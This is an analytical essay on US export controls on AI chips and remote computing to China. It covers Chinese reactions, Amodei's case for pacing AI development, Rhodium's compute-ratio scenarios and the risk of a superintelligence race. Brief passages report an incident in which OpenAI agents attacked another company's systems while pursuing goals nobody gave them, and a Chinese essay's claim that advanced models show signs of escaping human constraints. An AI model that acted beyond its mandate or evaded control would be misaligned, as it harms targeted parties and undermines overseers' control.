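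- **Five more countries.** Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk of resale to China. Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.
- **Chip factories.** Factories and packaging companies have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip falls outside the controls if its designer lacks American approval.

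The third change makes it harder to order chips through shell companies, as Huawei did at TSMC. The exemption in the second change gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors in Southeast Asia, and countries there may resent this.

Enforcement began quickly. On 23 November the Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian organisations to the Entity List. One was Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* reports that the department had stalled this listing for months, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others wanted it. Rentals will be harder to police than sales. Customs officers can inspect a shipment of chips, but a rental leaves only contracts and billing records, and a Chinese developer can rent through a company registered in another country.

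### Protests from Beijing, reassurance from chipmakers

China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that the United States was applying its law to other countries' trade (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). The commerce ministry said the rule went against what Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed, and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither ministry said what China would do. This initial response was milder than the one in October 2025, when Beijing answered a new American rule within ten days with its broadest controls on rare earths.

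Chinese AI chip designers told investors they were coping. In Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls*, Biren says it has already replaced the affected parts and services with Chinese or in-house ones, while Iluvatar CoreX and Enflame cite their partnerships with Chinese suppliers. Companies have reason to sound calm after bad news, so these statements are weak evidence of capability. They are more useful for the timing test, because Biren could hardly have replaced its suppliers in the nine days after the rule was announced. It had probably been responding to earlier restrictions or preparing for new ones.

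Investors were less calm, and shares in Biren, Iluvatar CoreX and MetaX fell to their lowest since listing before recovering slightly. The rule makes it harder for chip designers to get their products made, and investors seem to have given that more weight than the extra demand that should come from Chinese developers who can no longer rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia. An analyst told Yicai that even firms with enough orders might have to reconsider when, and at what scale, they could secure factory capacity. The same analyst thought foreign restrictions could speed up advanced chipmaking in China and help the country's factories, toolmakers and materials suppliers. Similarly, when Chinese firms were sanctioned in the past, share prices suggested that their suppliers would gain.

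### Amodei's argument for slowing both countries

In the autumn of 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave a new reason for tight controls on China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. One of his reasons is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build the next generation of AI. He thinks this has drastically sped up progress since about the summer. His other reason is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems. Amodei sees this as a warning about models that pursue goals nobody gave them, whereas *Sovereign by necessity?* mainly blames people at OpenAI for reducing the safeguards and failing to isolate the test.

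Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time well. He proposes three steps, which need not come strictly in order. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

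Amodei holds that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over China, because Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him warning that those projects would run the risks American companies are avoiding and might become able to dominate democracies militarily. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he therefore wants the United States to stop selling China advanced chips and chipmaking machines and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, again combines safety talks with China and "holding the line on export controls".

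An example with invented numbers shows what controls add to this plan. Suppose the United States is ahead by six months' worth of progress at today's speed. If it halves its speed and China does not, China catches up after twelve months. In that time the United States makes six months' worth of progress, so it gains six months for safety work, the same length as its lead. If controls also cut China's speed by a quarter, China needs twenty-four months to catch up, and the United States gains twelve months for safety work.

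The American lead looks too short for Amodei's plan. The estimates described earlier put the best open models, most of them Chinese, three to ten months behind the best closed ones, so the United States would gain less than the year or two he wants. The lead could be longer, since American companies hold stronger models that they have not released. But if these estimates are right, his plan does not work even on his own assumptions unless China also slows down.

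Anthropic had already made a case for using chips to slow China. Chhabra called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the most significant factor Washington could control. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the time to secure the American lead is limited. According to The Decoder, one estimate in the paper has Huawei's total computing power falling from 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2% in 2027. Yet Chinese developers are only months behind, which is puzzling if chips matter that much. Anthropic's explanation includes smuggling and rented computing, which the November rule is meant to stop. Alternatively, compute may matter less than Anthropic thinks. A year or two of strict enforcement would help show which explanation is right.

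The United States might also be able to slow down alone. *America First*, a Substack essay, observes that the need to coordinate with China depends on the belief that China would otherwise overtake. If Chinese developers make progress partly by studying American models and methods, a slower American industry would slow them too by giving them less to study. The United States could then slow down by more than its present lead without being overtaken. Amodei's rule is safest if Chinese developers can maintain their pace without an American example to follow, and nobody has measured how far they can.

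The plan looked like containment to Beijing. China's commerce ministry called the September essay proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted cooperation with China while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

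Stan remarks that the ministry was treating one executive's blog post as government policy. That was a doubtful assumption in September, since the US government had named Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February and cut off its best models in June. But two months later, Washington restricted remote access, as Amodei had asked. American officials may well have had their own reasons, but a Chinese official who had taken the essay for policy would now feel vindicated.

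### Rhodium's scenarios for 2030

Supporters of chip sales, including Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, see AI self-improvement as another step in the technology's normal development. They also argue that tighter controls would speed up China's self-reliance. In a December 2026 analysis for Rhodium Group, a research firm, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds estimated how selling chips and tightening controls would each affect compute.

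The comparison is between the compute installed in the United States and all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. Under the looser policy, Trump makes deals with China, and Chinese firms rent American chips through the big American cloud companies. Under the strict policy, the United States enforces its limits on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the licences for Nvidia's H200. The result also depends heavily on how fast China's own chip production grows.

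| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Looser rules** | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| **Strict rules** | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

The following comparison is inferred from Rhodium's figures and is not one of its findings. If Chinese output grows slowly under both policies, strict rules leave the United States with 17 times China's compute instead of five times. If output grows fast under both, the United States has five times China's compute under strict rules instead of three times. Strict rules therefore give the United States a larger lead whenever the policy does not affect how fast Chinese output grows.

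Critics argue that strict rules speed up the growth of output. In their best case, output would have grown slowly under looser rules but grows fast because of the strict ones, so the ratio is 5 to 1 under either policy. Within these scenarios, strict rules lose their 2030 advantage only if they alone turn slow growth into fast growth.

A higher chance of fast growth is not enough by itself. The ratios mean China would have about 20% or 33% as much compute as the United States under looser rules, and about 6% or 20% under strict ones, depending on whether growth is fast. If strict rules raised the chance of fast growth from 20% to 80% (again, invented numbers), China would have on average about 23% of American compute under looser rules and 17% under strict ones.

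The tie arises because access to American chips and fast growth at home would be worth about the same to China. With slow growth and strict rules, China would have 6% of the American total. Either looser rules or faster growth would add about 14 percentage points, assuming the American total is the same in every case. A Chinese industry provoked into growing fast would just make up for the American chips it had lost.

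The controls have brought Chinese suppliers more customers since 2022, but a lack of good machines limits advanced Chinese factories more than a lack of customers does. More demand would therefore add little output at first, though the revenue could pay for better machines and more factories by 2030.

The critics have a stronger argument about what happens after 2030. Under looser rules and slow growth, about 70% of China's compute (14 of the 20 percentage points) would depend on American chips or rentals that Washington could withdraw. Under strict rules and fast growth, China would have the same amount of compute, but most of it would come from Chinese factories that could keep expanding, and the United States would have lost both sales and leverage. Strict rules might also make Chinese output grow faster than in Rhodium's fast case, which would push the ratio below 5 to 1.

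The choice between the policies depends partly on which years matter most. If self-improving AI gives a decisive lead to whoever develops it first, and that could happen soon, the difference between 12 to 1 and 7 to 1 in 2027 is the strongest reason for strict rules. If its effects are gradual, the state of China's chip industry in the 2030s matters more.

Rhodium thinks fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of Trump's technology advisers will probably keep Washington between the two policies, while Beijing continues to pursue self-reliance. This middle course may be the worst of the three for containment, because half-enforced rules can convince China that it needs its own chips without denying it many American ones.

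### What a compute ratio leaves out

Compute is only one input to AI. The ratio does not count the compute that DeepSeek and others saved by designing models that need fewer calculations, or the experience of the people who train them. It also counts all compute the same, however it is divided or used. If a rival used most of its chips to serve customers, a developer with a fifth as many could still match the rival's largest training run by putting nearly all of them into one project. But if that fifth were split among ten companies, they would have to pool their chips to do so.

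Rhodium's ratio also compares compute installed in the United States with compute available to Chinese firms. It understates the American lead by leaving out compute that American companies own abroad, but overstates it by counting chips in the United States that are rented by foreign customers, possibly including Chinese ones.

Bauschard's broader objection is that a lead in AI models matters only if it lets one side do something the other cannot counter. A country might have the best model while its rival has better factories, more robots or AI in more hospitals, and drones still need minerals, motors and trained crews. The objection is a fair criticism of Amodei's essay, which does not explain how a slightly better Chinese model would lead to military domination. It is weaker if self-improvement makes a small lead grow quickly.

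### Is containment starting a race to superintelligence?

Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. The first state to build it might be able to dominate the others, which would make the security dilemma about as severe as Jervis thought it could be. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe three dangers of racing for it. A country that races might lose, the race might start a war, and the winner might fail to control the superintelligence it built.

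AI also has the features Jervis considered most dangerous. Nobody can count it the way they count missiles, and tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments could each believe they were ahead. Some analysts fear that superintelligence could find hidden submarines or build a perfect missile defence, and so neutralise a rival's nuclear deterrent. Others, including the political scientist James Fearon, think countermeasures would defeat even superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues reply that unfounded fears of a first strike could still make a government quick to attack in a crisis.

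Bauschard also warns of a danger that recalls Japan in 1941. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report that warned China might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if its leaders believed American companies were close to a lasting advantage. A very large American lead could look to Beijing "like a closing window". If so, the 17 to 1 ratio that makes strict rules look successful would also be the riskiest result in Rhodium's table.

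But China may not be racing at all. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, argues that the race is mainly an American story. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 paper he wrote with three others on technology companies' role in it, and conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". There are many American examples of such talk. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, and in September 2026 Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The announcement of the November rule even calls data-centre processors "super intelligence (SI) chips".

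China's treatment of Nvidia's H200 is better evidence for Ó hÉigeartaigh's view than any speech. A government determined to reach superintelligence first probably wouldn't leave hundreds of thousands of these chips in Hong Kong while its own developers were short of them. Beijing put the growth of its chip industry ahead of the fastest possible progress in AI, which makes sense if it is preparing for a long competition rather than a sprint.

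The controls could explain this restraint. A government with about a sixth of its rival's compute has little reason to enter a race it expects to lose, and might behave differently if it could buy unlimited chips. A defender of containment can therefore accept that China is not racing and still oppose loosening the rules. Evidence from before October 2022, when China could buy the best chips freely, would be a fairer test, but few governments took superintelligence seriously then.

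China's leaders now seem to take the risk of losing control of AI seriously. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, or runaway self-improvement, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, called it the strongest language on this risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

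The essay weakens the view that superintelligence is only an American concern, but it is not evidence of a race. A government that believes in an intelligence explosion might rush to start one before its rival, or it might seek an agreement to prevent one. The essay's emphasis on losing control fits the second response better and overlaps with Amodei's worries. But when Amodei ties cooperation on those worries to keeping China behind, Chinese officials have reason to suspect that American talk of safety is another means of containment.

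Evidence so far indicates that American restrictions have increased China's commitment to making its own chips. There is no comparable evidence that they have committed China to building superintelligence first. Signs of such a commitment would include a state programme that gathered the country's best chips in one laboratory, or a decision to allow in every H200 it could get for training.

### Shenzhen and the hotline

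The November rule took effect on the day that Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. It was their third meeting of the year. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes an hour of warm talks despite the friction over chips. Xi had met Trump at the airport, which he had never done for a foreign leader before. The rule did not stop the two governments from talking, but their trade truce runs only to 10 January 2027, and Beijing may be delaying its response.

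The AI guardrails between the United States and China are modest. At meetings earlier in 2026, the two governments agreed to improve communication about AI risks, and after Xi visited Washington in September, the White House announced steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could keep one government from mistaking an AI accident for an attack, one of the dangers Rendall and colleagues describe, but it would not limit what either country builds. The third step of Amodei's plan would need limits that each side could verify, and the United States would be asking China to accept them while trying to cut off its access to rented computing power.

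George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group, who was in Shenzhen, expected Trump and Xi to begin with easier subjects such as farm trade, partly to build trust. The two leaders planned to meet again in Miami in December.
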